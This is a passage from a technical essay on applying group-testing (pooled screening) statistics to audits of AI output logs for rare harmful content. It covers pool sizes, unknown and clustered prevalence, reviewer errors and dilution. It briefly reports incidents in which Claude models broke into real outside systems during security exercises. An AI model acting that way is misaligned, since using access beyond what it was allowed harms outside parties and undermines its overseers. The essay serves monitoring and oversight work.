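The auditor tests A whenever R is positive, and tests B only when A is positive. This gives the same kind of sum as the shortest-path recursion, and it is much easier to calculate by hand than the original form.

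It also shows why the auditor should test the safer part first. The auditor saves a test when A is clean, which is more likely if A is the safer part. For two outputs with risks of 23% and 25%, the expected total is 1.653 tests if the auditor checks the safer one first after a positive pooled result, and 1.673 if the auditor checks the riskier one first.

Malinovsky and colleagues give an example with eleven outputs whose risks rise in equal steps from 5% to 25%. The best first pools are the six safest outputs, the next three and the two riskiest. If the pool of six is positive, which happens 47% of the time, the auditor tests its three safest members together. If these are clean, the other three must include a harmful output. The pools take 2.98, 2.19 and 1.65 tests on average, or 6.82 in total. That is about 0.50 tests per output in the safest pool and 0.83 in the riskiest.

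### Results with perfect tests

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated populations, drawing each person's risk at random from a distribution with a chosen mean and averaging over 1,000 draws. With 100 people and a mean risk of 1%, it needed 8.8 tests, compared with 17.3 for a two-stage scheme with sorted pools and an entropy bound of 7.4. The algorithm exceeds the bound by a larger proportion when positives are very rare. At a mean risk of 0.1%, it needed 1.86 tests against a bound of 1.08, partly because 100 people are too few to fill the large pools needed at such a low risk.

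The main competing method, which Black, Bilder and Tebbs published in 2015, splits positive pools by a rule of thumb. It needed 14.9 tests in the same simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that method was limited to three stages, as Malinovsky and colleagues could not get its four-stage version to run for 100 people. The four-stage version did run for 20 people, and the gap was much smaller, at 2.40 tests against 2.05.

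They also applied the algorithm to 3,883 people whom a US health survey had screened for oral HPV, a viral infection that 8.1% of them had. They estimated each person's risk from gender, age, ethnicity, smoking and number of sexual partners, using a regression fitted to an earlier round of the survey. The algorithm formed 442 first pools, ranging from single people to a group of 89, and needed 1,588 tests. The rival method needed 1,894 tests when it started from the same first pools and used at most three stages. With four stages and first pools of 20, it needed 1,907.

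These figures combine the benefit of better splitting with the benefit of knowing individual risks. *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening* (Malinovsky and Albert, 2021) gives results that separate the two. For 100 people who all have a risk of 1%, the best design of this kind needs 9.69 tests. When risks vary around a mean of 1%, it needs 8.72. An auditor who ignored the variation and pooled people at random would still need 9.69, so knowing the risks saves about 10%. The saving is about 5% at a mean risk of 0.1% and 16% at a mean risk of 20%.

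For the HPV data, interpolating in the same tables suggests that the best design without individual risks would need about 1,700 tests. Most of the saving over 3,883 single tests therefore seems to come from pooling itself. But the survey gives only one set of results, and age and smoking are fairly weak predictors of infection.

### What "optimal" covers

The algorithm finds the best design only among hierarchical designs with sorted pools. In a hierarchical design, the auditor tests two outputs together only if every earlier test included both or neither.

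Sorting is best for Dorfman's scheme, but it may not be once the auditor can infer a result without a test. Hwang ignored such inferences because "the mathematics to obtain optimal procedures would be extremely complicated". Malinovsky's 2016 paper shows that they can make an unsorted design better. With the same four outputs as before, two at 1% and two at 40%, pairing each safe output with a risky one and using inference takes 2.832 tests on average, compared with 2.838 for the best sorted design. When a mixed pair tests positive, the auditor tests the safe output first. It is probably clean, and if so, the risky one must be harmful and doesn't need its own test.

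The loss in that example is only 0.2%, and in a four-unit example from the 2018 paper it is about 0.3%. Both examples use risks far above those of most outputs in a log. In *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure*, Malinovsky and Skorniakov (2025) write that the best order in general is still unknown, more than 60 years after Sobel posed the problem. They prove that testing in pairs is best for a sorted list, but only when every risk is between about 29% and 38%. An auditor should probably sort the outputs and accept the small loss.

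The hierarchical restriction adds more tests. When part A of a positive run tests positive, the outputs in B return to their original risks. A hierarchical design must test them as a separate group, but without that restriction the auditor could return them to the untested outputs and form a new, larger pool. Malinovsky and Albert report that the best sorted design with this freedom needs 7.73 tests for 100 people at a mean risk of 1%, compared with 8.72 for the hierarchical design and an entropy bound of 7.47. However, its tests have to run one after another, since each pool depends on the previous result, while a hierarchical design lets the auditor test all the first pools at once. For a log of a million outputs, that seems worth about 13% more tests, although an auditor could also split the log into blocks and run the sequential design on them in parallel.

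A limit on stages is harder to include here than in the shortest-path recursion. Malinovsky and colleagues call it "a very difficult optimization problem". They suggest following the unlimited design for all but the last permitted stage, then testing everything left individually. This shortcut can require many more tests than the best design. For a nested design with equal risks of 0.1% and a limit of three stages, it would test pools of 729, then 243, then single outputs. That would take 0.219 tests per output, more than seven times the 0.029 of the best three-stage design.

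A better option is to give up the inference and test all parts of a positive pool in the same round. The expected number of tests is then a sum over the parts, so the number of remaining stages can again be a second state variable. The search takes longer because it must consider cutting each run into any number of parts.

### How long the calculation takes

The algorithm of Malinovsky and colleagues took less than a second for 100 people on an ordinary laptop. In one of their tests, the four-stage version of the rival method took 0.85 seconds for 10 people and 53 minutes for 60. Its running time grew about fivefold for every ten people added.

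The algorithm checks every place to cut every run of outputs, which makes about N³/6 combinations. That is about 170,000 for 100 outputs and ten billion for the 3,883 people in the HPV data. A log of a million outputs has over 10^17, more than most auditors can compute. Malinovsky and Skorniakov note that a 2025 result cut the time from N³ to N² for the related problem in which the auditor may recombine outputs but must keep to a fixed order. For a million outputs, N² is still a trillion steps.

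Limiting pool size solves most of this problem. If no pool holds more than M outputs, the algorithm only checks runs of up to M outputs, and the number of combinations is about N·M²/2. For a million outputs and pools of at most 81, that is about 3.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can handle. The auditor can also divide the outputs into bands of similar risk and use the shortest-path recursion separately in each.

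### What a cheap classifier would add

In an audit of AI outputs, a classifier that takes little compute could score each output's risk. The auditor would place low-scoring outputs in large pools and high-scoring ones in small pools, and test the most suspicious individually. A simple cut-off for individual testing is reasonable because of a theorem of Yao and Hwang. Malinovsky's 2018 paper reports their result that if some optimal procedure tests one unit individually, then some optimal procedure tests every riskier unit individually.

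A good classifier should separate outputs much more sharply than age and smoking separate people with HPV. Suppose a log of a million outputs contains 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier places 900 of them among its 10,000 most suspicious outputs. The prevalence in that band is 9%, and the best nested design starts with pools of nine and takes about 5,500 tests. Among the other 990,000 outputs the prevalence is about 0.01%, and the best design starts with pools of 6,561 and takes about 2,400 tests. The total is about 7,900 tests, compared with 18,000 without scores. It is also below the entropy bound of 11,400 tests for any design that ignores the scores.

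Scores help less if the reviewer can't handle large pools. With pools of at most 81 outputs, the auditor needs about 18,900 tests with scores and 24,200 without. Most of the 18,900 are first-stage tests in the low-risk band, where nearly every result is negative and only larger pools would reduce the number of tests. These counts exclude running the classifier on every output.

The classifier's scores also have to be accurate as probabilities, because the pool sizes depend on the risks themselves and not only on how the outputs rank. If the classifier assigns a risk of 0.01% to outputs that are harmful 0.1% of the time, almost every pool of 6,561 will be positive and the first stage will clear very few outputs. To prevent this, the auditor can review a random sample from each band and replace the classifier's scores with the rates found there, although a band with a risk as low as 0.01% would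 need a very large sample.

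## Prevalence that is unknown or clustered

The designs so far assume that the auditor knows the prevalence p and that harmful outputs occur independently of one another. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a real log. AI companies have begun to publish measured rates of harmful outputs, which give some idea of how far off a guess at p could be.

### Measured rates

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, it found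 severe potential to distort beliefs, which means that the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Anthropic's summary of the study gives severe rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

These rates measure the risk of harm. Signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief were rarer, at 0.048%. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the published rates are probably a little low. It also removed conversations with malicious users, so the count excludes deliberate misuse. But the choice of threshold matters far more. In the summary's chart, about 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential to distort beliefs and about 1 in 60 had mild potential. If an auditor counted all three levels as harmful, the prevalence would be about 2.2% instead of the 0.076% for severe potential alone,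 and the best pool for Dorfman's scheme would shrink from 37 conversations to seven.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measures misbehaviour per reply. A model graded the last reply in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rate per conversation can be higher, because each reply is another chance to go wrong. For conversations with ten replies, it could be up to ten times the rate per reply, or hardly higher if the bad replies tend to fall in the same conversations.

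The rarest recorded events come from agents. After learning that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training, and found seven runs in which this had happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of tasks by its internal coding agents over five months, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

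| What counts as harmful | Rate | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting something as true that the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 0.32% | reply | Williams and colleagues |
| Disallowed sexual content | 0.11% | reply | Williams and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | conversation | Sharma and colleagues |
| Disallowed sexual content involving minors | 0.012% | reply | Williams and colleagues |
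| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 0.0037% | reply | Williams and colleagues |
| Breaking into a real outside system | 0.0000015% | transcript | Anthropic |

Grader errors make the low rates uncertain. The self-harm figure is 3.7 replies per 100,000, so if a grader wrongly flagged two harmless replies per 100,000, those errors would account for more than half of it. An auditor who knows the grader's false-positive rate f and sensitivity r can apply the standard correction, which subtracts f from the measured rate and divides the result by r − f. At these prevalences, though, measuring f precisely enough would require grading hundreds of thousands of harmless replies.

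### One log, many prevalences

In the ChatGPT log, the rate of fabricated facts is about 90 times the rate of self-harm, so no single pool size suits both. With two-stage pooling, an auditor looking only for self-harm would do best with pools of about 165 replies, which would take 0.012 tests per reply. For fabricated facts, the best pools hold about 18 replies.

What the reviewer is asked therefore matters as much as pool size. Suppose the auditor builds pools of 165 but asks whether they contain any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The 20 rates add up to about 1.4%, so if the kinds seldom overlap, about 91% of the pools will test positive. The common failures would then make the rare one hard to find. An auditor who cares most about a rare and serious harm should probably screen for it separately.

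An auditor who wants to find all the harms should combine them in one screen, as long as the reviewer can judge the broader question as well as the narrower ones. Eleven of the 20 categories concern disallowed content or the handling of vulnerable users, and their rates add up to 0.31%. One two-stage screen for all eleven needs about 0.11 tests per reply, while eleven separate screens, each with its best pool size, need about 0.32 in total. The combined screen needs fewer because the number of tests per reply in Dorfman's method grows with the square root of p, and the square root of a sum is smaller than the sum of the square roots.

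### The penalty for a wrong guess

Suppose the auditor assumes a prevalence of 0.001 and uses two-stage pools of 32. If the true prevalence is 0.01, screening requires 0.31 tests per output, while pools of 11, the best size, would need only 0.20. If the true prevalence is 0.0001, screening requires 0.034 tests per output, while the best pool size would need 0.020.

A simple formula covers other cases. With the approximation 1/m + mp for the cost, a true prevalence that is r times the assumed one makes the cost exceed the best possible by a factor of

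(1 + r) / (2√r)

The factor is the same for r and 1/r. Being wrong by a factor of two requires 6% more tests, a factor of four 25% more, and a factor of ten about 74% more. For the guess that was ten times too low, the exact figure is 57%, because the approximation overstates the number of tests when many pools are positive. In absolute terms, a guess that is too low is much worse: in a log of a million outputs, it wastes about 111,000 tests in this example, compared with 14,500 for the guess that was too high.

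Nested designs are far more forgiving. The table gives expected tests per million outputs for designs chosen on the assumption that p = 0.001.

| True prevalence | Two stages, pools of 32 | Best two-stage design | Seven stages, starting at 729 | Best nested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 34,000 | 20,000 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 63,000 | 63,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 306,000 | 196,000 | 122,000 | 118,000 |

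When harm is ten times more common than expected, nearly every pool of 729 tests positive, so the first stage rules out almost nothing. But that stage takes only about 1,400 tests, and the later stages still divide the log into pools of a reasonable size, so the mistake adds only about 4% to the total number of tests. An auditor who is unsure of p and can use several stages should therefore err toward larger pools at the start.

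Williams and colleagues give rates for nine kinds of disallowed content before and after each of three model releases, which suggest how wrong a guess based on last month's log is likely to be. In 25 of the 27 comparisons the rate changed by less than a factor of four, so an auditor who reused the old pool size would have run less than 25% more tests than necessary. Both exceptions were for extremist content, which rose 18-fold with one release and nearly sixfold with another, but it was among the rarest categories, so those increases are based on small numbers of cases. Rates of other failures can also change substantially. Replies that misstated what a tool had returned rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Later, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour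 as an earlier model, Sol.

### Learning the prevalence from a first batch

The auditor can do better than guess, because the first pools in a screen already carry information about p. If a fraction f of pools of size m test positive, and tests never err, the estimate is

p = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/m)

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 pools of 32 at random from a log of a million outputs. On average, about 275 will be positive if p is 0.01, 32 if it is 0.001 and three if it is 0.0001, so the auditor can easily tell these cases apart. The auditor then resets the pool size for the other 968,000 outputs. At p = 0.01, the whole screen takes about 199,000 tests, compared with 306,000 if the auditor had kept to pools of 32. Knowing p from the start would have saved only about 3,000 tests, because the first batch is also part of the screen.

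Three positive pools give a rough estimate of p, which might easily be off by a factor of two, but an error that size adds only about 6% to the number of tests. At p = 0.0001, a batch has no positives about 4% of the time, and the formula then gives p = 0 and an infinite pool size. Williams and colleagues handle zero counts in their data by adding half a case to the count and one to the sample size, and the same adjustment would work here. Testing outputs one at a time would require a much larger batch. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that in a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure must have a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

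Yeh, Wong and Zhou (2026), in *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments*, make this kind of learning a stage in its own right. The investigator starts from a pilot study or earlier data, works out the most informative pool sizes for that starting value, collects results and re-estimates. The cycle repeats until the estimate settles, and only then does the screening begin. Their method estimates the test's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) along with the prevalence, using the chance that a pool of x items tests positive:

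Se − (Se + Sp − 1)·q^x

This equation also shows that false alarms distort an estimate of p much less when it comes from pools. Suppose p is 0.001, the reviewer never misses a harmful output, and specificity is 99% for both pools and single outputs. Single outputs test positive 1.1% of the time, so an auditor who ignored false alarms would estimate p at 11 times its true value. Pools of 32 test positive 4.1% of the time, and the same auditor would estimate p at 0.0013. The pooled estimate is closer because a false alarm on a pool counts as only one harmful output among 32.

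If the log keeps growing, the auditor can repeat the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does something similar for its users' posts. Every day, the company draws a random sample that favours posts a classifier scores as risky, and a language model labels them. The company then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky posts. An auditor could choose the first batch in the same way and find more harmful outputs for the same effort.

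The first batch should come from the whole log, because a batch from the first day alone could be badly unrepresentative. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

### Harmful outputs that come in clusters

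All seven runs in which Claude broke into outside systems came from security exercises built by a single partner, and four came from the same exercise. Prevalence also varies by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Harmful replies probably cluster by account too, since someone who has obtained one may well ask for more.

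If the auditor shuffles the log before forming pools, clustering doesn't change the expected number of tests. The expected number of positive pools then depends only on how many harmful outputs there are, so the earlier formulas hold almost exactly. But shuffling gives up the chance to save tests by keeping clustered harmful outputs in the same pools.

A log might hold a million outputs from 10,000 accounts, 100 from each, with 1,000 harmful outputs in total. If the harmful outputs are spread at random, they fall in about 985 of the 31,250 pools of 32, and the two-stage screen takes about 63,000 tests. If they instead all come from 50 accounts, with 20 in each, and the auditor sorts the log by account before dividing it into pools, each account's outputs fall in four pools. At most 200 pools then contain harmful outputs, and the screen takes fewer than 38,000 tests.

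Most of those tests are now in the first stage, so larger pools are better. With one pool per account, the auditor runs 10,000 pooled tests and 5,000 single ones, for a total of 15,000. Random pools of the same size would need 105,000 tests. If the reviewer can handle very large pools, the auditor can also pool whole accounts, starting with 81 at a time and dividing by three at each stage. Finding the 50 harmful accounts then takes about 680 tests. This brings the total to about 5,700, compared with 18,000 for the best nested design on a shuffled log.

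Armendáriz and colleagues assume independent samples and cite separate work on populations where samples are correlated within communities. The basic advantage of pooling by community, here by account, is easy to prove. Suppose each output in an account is harmful with the same probability P, independently of the others once P is fixed, and P varies between accounts with an average of p. A pool of m outputs from one account is clean with probability (1 − P)^m. This is convex in P, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least (1 − p)^m, the probability that a pool of m outputs from m different accounts is clean. Single-account pools are therefore positive no more often, on average, than mixed pools, and equally often if harm does not cluster by account.

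Clustering also lowers the entropy bound, because fewer sets of harmful outputs are possible. If the auditor knows that the 1,000 harmful outputs come from 50 accounts with 20 in each, the bound falls from about 11,400 tests to about 3,900. Almost 90% of those 3,900 tests are for finding which outputs within the 50 accounts are harmful, so an auditor who only needs to identify the accounts could use far fewer.

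The nested cost formula uses independence only to set the probability that a pool of m outputs is positive, 1 − q^m. When harmful outputs are clustered by account, the auditor can replace this probability with the share of account-based pools of size m that test positive in a first batch, then run the same shortest-path recursion to choose the stages. The resulting design can be very different. In the example, about a fifth of an account's outputs are harmful once the account tests positive, so the auditor should go almost straight to single tests instead of narrowing down through pools of 27, nine and three.

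Account-based pools give poor estimates of prevalence. In the example, a pool of 32 outputs from a single account is positive about 0.5% of the time. Applying the formula for independent outputs to that rate gives a prevalence of 0.00016, less than a sixth of the true value. Reading whole accounts is also risky, because a batch of 100 accounts contains 10,000 outputs but has about a 60% chance of including none of the 50 harmful accounts. The auditor should estimate p from outputs drawn at random and use account-based pools only to choose the design.

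Knowing where harm tends to cluster helps in arranging the pools, but it is a weak reason to leave the rest of the log unread. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from security exercises in which its staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained one of the four incidents.

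## Missed cases and false alarms

The cost formulas so far assume that tests never err. If the reviewer makes mistakes, an auditor has to track how many harmful outputs a design finds as well as how many tests it takes. We assume for now that sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same for a pool of any size as for a single output.

### How misses compound

In a nested design such as Dorfman's, a harmful output must test positive at every stage to be found. If errors are independent and each test has sensitivity Se, a design with S stages has an overall sensitivity of Se^S. *Pooling of coronavirus tests under unknown prevalence* gives the two-stage case, Se^2.

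| Sensitivity of one test | Two stages | Seven stages | Eleven stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

To find 95% of harmful outputs in seven stages, the auditor needs a sensitivity of about 99.3% in each test.

Misses also make an audit look more efficient by reducing the number of tests. If tests can miss but never raise false alarms, each term (1 − q^(mᵢ))/mᵢ₊₁ in the formula for the number of tests in a nested design is multiplied by Seⁱ, because the auditor stops following an output once a test has missed it. In a log of a million outputs with p = 0.001, the seven-stage design takes about 18,000 tests when tests are perfect. When Se is 0.95, it takes about 15,200 but misses 300 of the 1,000 harmful outputs.

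### Whether misses are independent

The table would be far too pessimistic if the reviewer tended to miss the same outputs every time. In the epidemic modelled in *Optimizing and evaluating PCR-based pooled screening during COVID-19 pandemics*, a single test finds 67% of infections while infections are rising. If misses were independent, a two-stage design would find 45%, but the model gives 59% for pools of 30, even though it includes dilution. This is probably because both tests miss people who carry little virus and detect people who carry a lot.

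A reviewer of text may well behave in the same way. If it doesn't recognise a coded request for a weapon, it will probably miss the request in every pool and again when it reads the output alone. Suppose the reviewer always misses 5% of harmful outputs and always catches the rest. Every design then finds 95% of harmful outputs, whether it has two stages or eleven, and repeating a test doesn't raise that share.

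A reviewer might instead catch a harmful output every time it reads that output alone but miss it among 728 others. If the reviewer can spot in a smaller pool anything it can spot in a larger one, the overall sensitivity equals the sensitivity for the largest pool. To miss fewer harmful outputs, the auditor should then make the first pools smaller, since removing later stages would not help.

An auditor can find out which pattern a reviewer's errors most resemble by testing known harmful outputs more than once. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.95 checks 1,000 of them twice, it would miss two or three both times if its errors were independent, or 50 if it always missed the same outputs. Testing the same outputs both alone and in pools shows how much pooling affects detection. A real reviewer will probably show a mixture of all three patterns.

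### The floor that false alarms set

False alarms add to the cost because the auditor has to follow them up. Verdun, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Group Testing for SARS-CoV-2 Allows for Up to 10-Fold Efficiency Increase*, give the cost of Dorfman's scheme with errors as

1/m + Se·(1 − q^m) + (1 − Sp)·q^m

The last two terms add up to the chance that a pool tests positive. At p = 0.00001, pools of 317 require 0.0063 tests per output when tests are perfect and about 0.016 when Sp = 0.99. A log of a million outputs divides into about 3,155 such pools, of which ten contain something harmful. About 31 clean pools also test positive, and following them up takes nearly 10,000 single tests that find nothing.

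Changing the pool size doesn't solve this. At least 1% of pools test positive whatever their size, so at least 1% of outputs need an individual test. A two-stage design therefore needs at least 1 − Sp tests per output (0.01 here), however rare harm becomes.

A middle stage avoids most of the wasted tests. Suppose the auditor starts with pools of 320 and splits each positive one into 16 pools of 20. A false alarm in the first stage now usually leads to 16 further tests instead of 320, and the total falls to 0.0041 tests per output, less than two stages would need even with perfect tests. Pool sizes chosen for three stages, 1,850 and then 50, lower it to 0.0018. But a harmful output must now test positive three times to be caught, so at Se = 0.95 the overall sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.86. If the log contains ten harmful outputs, adding the middle stage saves some 14,000 tests but misses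 about half an output more, on average.

The auditor could also repeat the test on each positive pool before opening it. Malina (1995) analyses similar procedures for screening blood for HIV, in which the laboratory retests groups and samples several times before classifying them as positive. In the example, 41 extra tests would clear nearly all of the 31 false alarms and cut the total for the log from about 16,100 tests to about 6,200. Overall sensitivity would again fall to 0.86, because a harmful output is still found only if three tests come back positive.

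Repeating a test helps only if false alarms are random. A harmless crime story might trigger the reviewer every time, and then only splitting the pool will isolate it. Such outputs also undermine the assumption that specificity is the same for every pool size. *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve* (Yang and Hong, 2026) lets a pool's false-alarm rate differ from a single test's, because contamination or cross-reactions can add up across samples. If 1% of harmless outputs always trigger the reviewer, about 96% of clean pools of 317 will test positive. The audit is then effectively working at a prevalence of 1%, where even the best nested design needs about 0.12 tests per output. It therefore matters a great deal in an audit of rare harms whether a specificity of 99% reflects random errors or a fixed set of harmless outputs that always trigger the reviewer.

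### Ten tests for 3,883 people

Malinovsky and colleagues show that a design chosen only to minimise the number of tests can miss almost all cases, even when the designer allows for test errors. They used the HPV survey of 3,883 people, 315 of them infected, and set both sensitivity and specificity at 0.95. They extended their dynamic programme to include these errors and searched for the design with the fewest expected tests. That design used 10 tests and found 1% of the cases, or about three people.

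The original programme had chosen its design on the assumption that tests were perfect. With the same error rates, that design used 1,606 tests and found 89.5% of the cases, with an overall specificity of 98.5%. The rival method of Black, Bilder and Tebbs needed 1,877 tests and found 87.0% of the cases.

The cause is that a negative result ends testing on a pool, whether or not the result is right. When the aim is only to save tests, a false negative on a big pool full of cases is the best outcome. A simple design within the rules of the algorithm shows how far this can go. The tester pools everyone, and the result is almost certainly positive. The tester then sets aside the riskiest person and tests all the others as one pool. This test has a 5% chance of missing every case in the pool. If it does, the tester concludes that the person set aside must be the infected one and stops. Otherwise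 the tester tests that person individually and repeats the procedure with the rest. Each round takes two tests and has a 5% chance of ending the whole screen, so the expected total is about 38 tests for a population of any size. On average, about 18 people are tested individually before a single false negative clears everyone still in the pool.

Simulations by Malinovsky and colleagues are consistent with such a ceiling. For 100 people with a mean risk of 30%, the design that minimised the number of tests while allowing for test error used 37 tests on average and found 34% of cases. The design made for perfect tests used 74 and found 93%. With only 20 people and a mean risk of 1%, there is much less room to save tests by exploiting errors, and the first design found 80% of cases and the second 87%.

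Designing as if tests were perfect is a reasonable workaround at the 8% prevalence of the HPV data, where most people pass through few stages. But it gives no protection against missed cases when harm is rare. The seven-stage design missed 30% of harmful outputs.

### Pricing and preventing misses

The more principled remedy is to treat each missed output as equivalent to a chosen number of tests, and minimise the combined total. According to *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?*, Graff and Roeloffs did this in 1972 by minimising a weighted sum of the expected numbers of tests, false positives and false negatives. Wein and Zenios (1996), in *Pooled Testing for HIV Screening*, used dynamic programming to minimise such a sum for donated blood. After each result, the blood bank can release the whole pool, discard it or divide it for further tests. Their simulations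 showed significant savings without a loss of accuracy, but only when the rule for classifying a pool depended on its size. An auditor whose reviewer scores pools could similarly set a lower threshold for large ones.

The table compares different numbers of stages for a log of a million outputs with p = 0.001, Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.99. It assumes independent errors and near-optimal pool sizes in each case.

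| Stages | Pool sizes before single tests | Expected tests | Harmful outputs found, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | 1,000,000 | 950 |
| Two | 32 | 70,900 | 902 |
| Three | 100, 10 | 29,800 | 857 |
| Four | 180, 30, 6 | 21,100 | 815 |
| Five | 256, 64, 16, 4 | 17,900 | 774 |
| Seven | 729, 243, 81, 27, 9, 3 | 15,500 | 698 |

Among these designs, seven stages are best only if the auditor would run fewer than about 30 extra tests to avoid missing one harmful output. Four stages are best between roughly 80 and 200 tests, three between 200 and 900, and two between 900 and nearly 20,000. Above that, testing every output individually is best. At one cent per test, pooling is therefore worthwhile unless finding one more harmful output is worth about $200 or more, as it surely is for many serious harms.

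*Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?* calls weights on misses and false alarms subjective and hard to justify, and reports that some recent work argues for minimising the number of tests alone. That work compared designs chosen by test count with designs chosen by the ratio of tests to correct classifications. But when positives are rare, misses barely change this ratio. At p = 0.001, an auditor who cleared the whole log unread would classify 99.9% of outputs correctly.

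In that critique, Haber, Malinovsky and Albert prefer to set a minimum sensitivity and use as few tests as possible while meeting it. If misses are independent, a minimum overall sensitivity is equivalent to a limit on the number of stages. For example, a minimum of 0.85 allows up to three stages at Se = 0.95, and a minimum of 0.95 allows up to five at Se = 0.99. The auditor can then use the shortest-path recursion with that limit, after adjusting its costs for errors. A minimum is easier to defend to outsiders than a price, although it doesn't show how many tests the last few finds require.

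Both approaches take the accuracy of each test as given. Testing pools repeatedly, an idea that goes back to Graff and Roeloffs, can improve it. *False Negative Mitigation in Group Testing for COVID-19 Screening* (Alizad-Rahvar, Vafadar and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that tests every pool once and retests only the negative ones. A pool counts as negative only after two negative results, so a miss rate of 20% falls to 4% if errors are independent. *Modified Dorfman procedure for pool tests with dilution* (2020) gives the general rule for up to r tests. A pool's sensitivity rises from Se to 1 − (1 − Se)^r and its specificity falls from Sp to Sp^r, so the auditor gets fewer misses but more false alarms.

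If the auditor repeats every negative test once in the table's seven-stage design, including tests on single outputs, the expected number of tests roughly doubles to about 30,600, and the number of harmful outputs found rises from 698 to 983. The three-stage design takes almost as many tests and finds only 857. If errors are independent, an auditor therefore does better to repeat tests in the seven-stage design than to cut stages. But if the reviewer always misses the same outputs, the 15,000 extra tests find no more harmful outputs. The second test should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, perhaps by using another model or prompt.

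Alizad-Rahvar and colleagues also propose mixing each group with each of its two neighbours, so that every sample goes into two pools and no two pools are the same. They screened 263 people this way and identified two infected people with 98 tests.

### What the programme has to remember

Errors also complicate the dynamic programming, because the best way to handle a positive pool depends on earlier test results. At p = 0.001, Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.99, a pool of nine drawn fresh from the log that tests positive has only a 46% chance of being contaminated. If the nine came from a pool of 27 that had also tested positive, the chance is 97%. It makes sense to open the pool at once when the chance is 97%, but at 46% it may be worth testing the pool again first.

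The programme must therefore carry the current probability that the pool is contaminated, π, along with its size. A positive result changes π to

Se·π / (Se·π + (1 − Sp)·(1 − π))

and a negative result changes it to

(1 − Se)·π / ((1 − Se)·π + Sp·(1 − π))

When the auditor splits a pool of m into parts of size d, each part starts with a probability of π(1 − q^d)/(1 − q^m) of containing a harmful output.

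With a price λ on each missed output, the auditor has three options at every pool. Let W(m, π) be the lowest expected cost from there on:

- Clearing the pool costs λ times the expected number of harmful outputs in it, which is π·mp/(1 − q^m).
- Testing the pool costs 1 plus the expected value of W(m, ·) at the updated probability.
- Splitting the pool costs (m/d) times the value of W for one part.

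W(m, π) is the smallest of the three. For a single output, the auditor can't split it but can declare it harmful, with a penalty for a possible false alarm. The recursion needs a limit on repeated tests to stay finite, and a grid of perhaps a few hundred values for π. The grid makes the recursion a few hundred times larger than the version for perfect tests, but still manageable.

Treating the parts of a split pool separately ignores what is already known about the whole pool. Suppose the pool of nine with a 97% chance of contamination is split into threes and all three test negative. The usual rule would clear all nine outputs, but there is still about a 60% chance that one of them is harmful, so the auditor should test them again.

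The error-adjusted programme of Malinovsky and colleagues doesn't track π. It conditions only on the latest positive result, so it treats both pools of nine alike. It also assumes, as one can with perfect tests, that if one part of a positive pool tests negative, the other must be positive. When tests can err, the positive result may have been a false alarm or the negative one a miss, so an auditor should be reluctant to skip tests on that basis.

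### Dilution

All these calculations give a pool of 729 the same sensitivity as a single output. Hwang (1976), in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*, dropped that assumption by studying groups with a few defective items that a test may mistake for groups with none, especially when the group is large. Hwang attached a loss to each such mistake and worked out the pool size with the lowest expected cost. The sensitivity for a pool of m in that model is

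p / (1 − (1 − p)^(m^d))

where d runs from 0 to 1. At d = 0 the sensitivity is 1 for every pool. At d = 1 it equals the chance that one randomly chosen member of a contaminated pool is positive, so the pooled test does no better than examining one member and ignoring the rest. When positives are rare, the formula is close to m^(−d).

Even a small d substantially lowers sensitivity in large pools. At d = 0.075, sensitivity is about 0.77 for a pool of 32 and 0.61 for a pool of 729. The seven-stage design would find only 18% of harmful outputs if misses at different pool sizes were independent, but 61% if an output detected in a large pool were always detected in smaller ones. An auditor can't tell from the dilution curve alone which figure applies.

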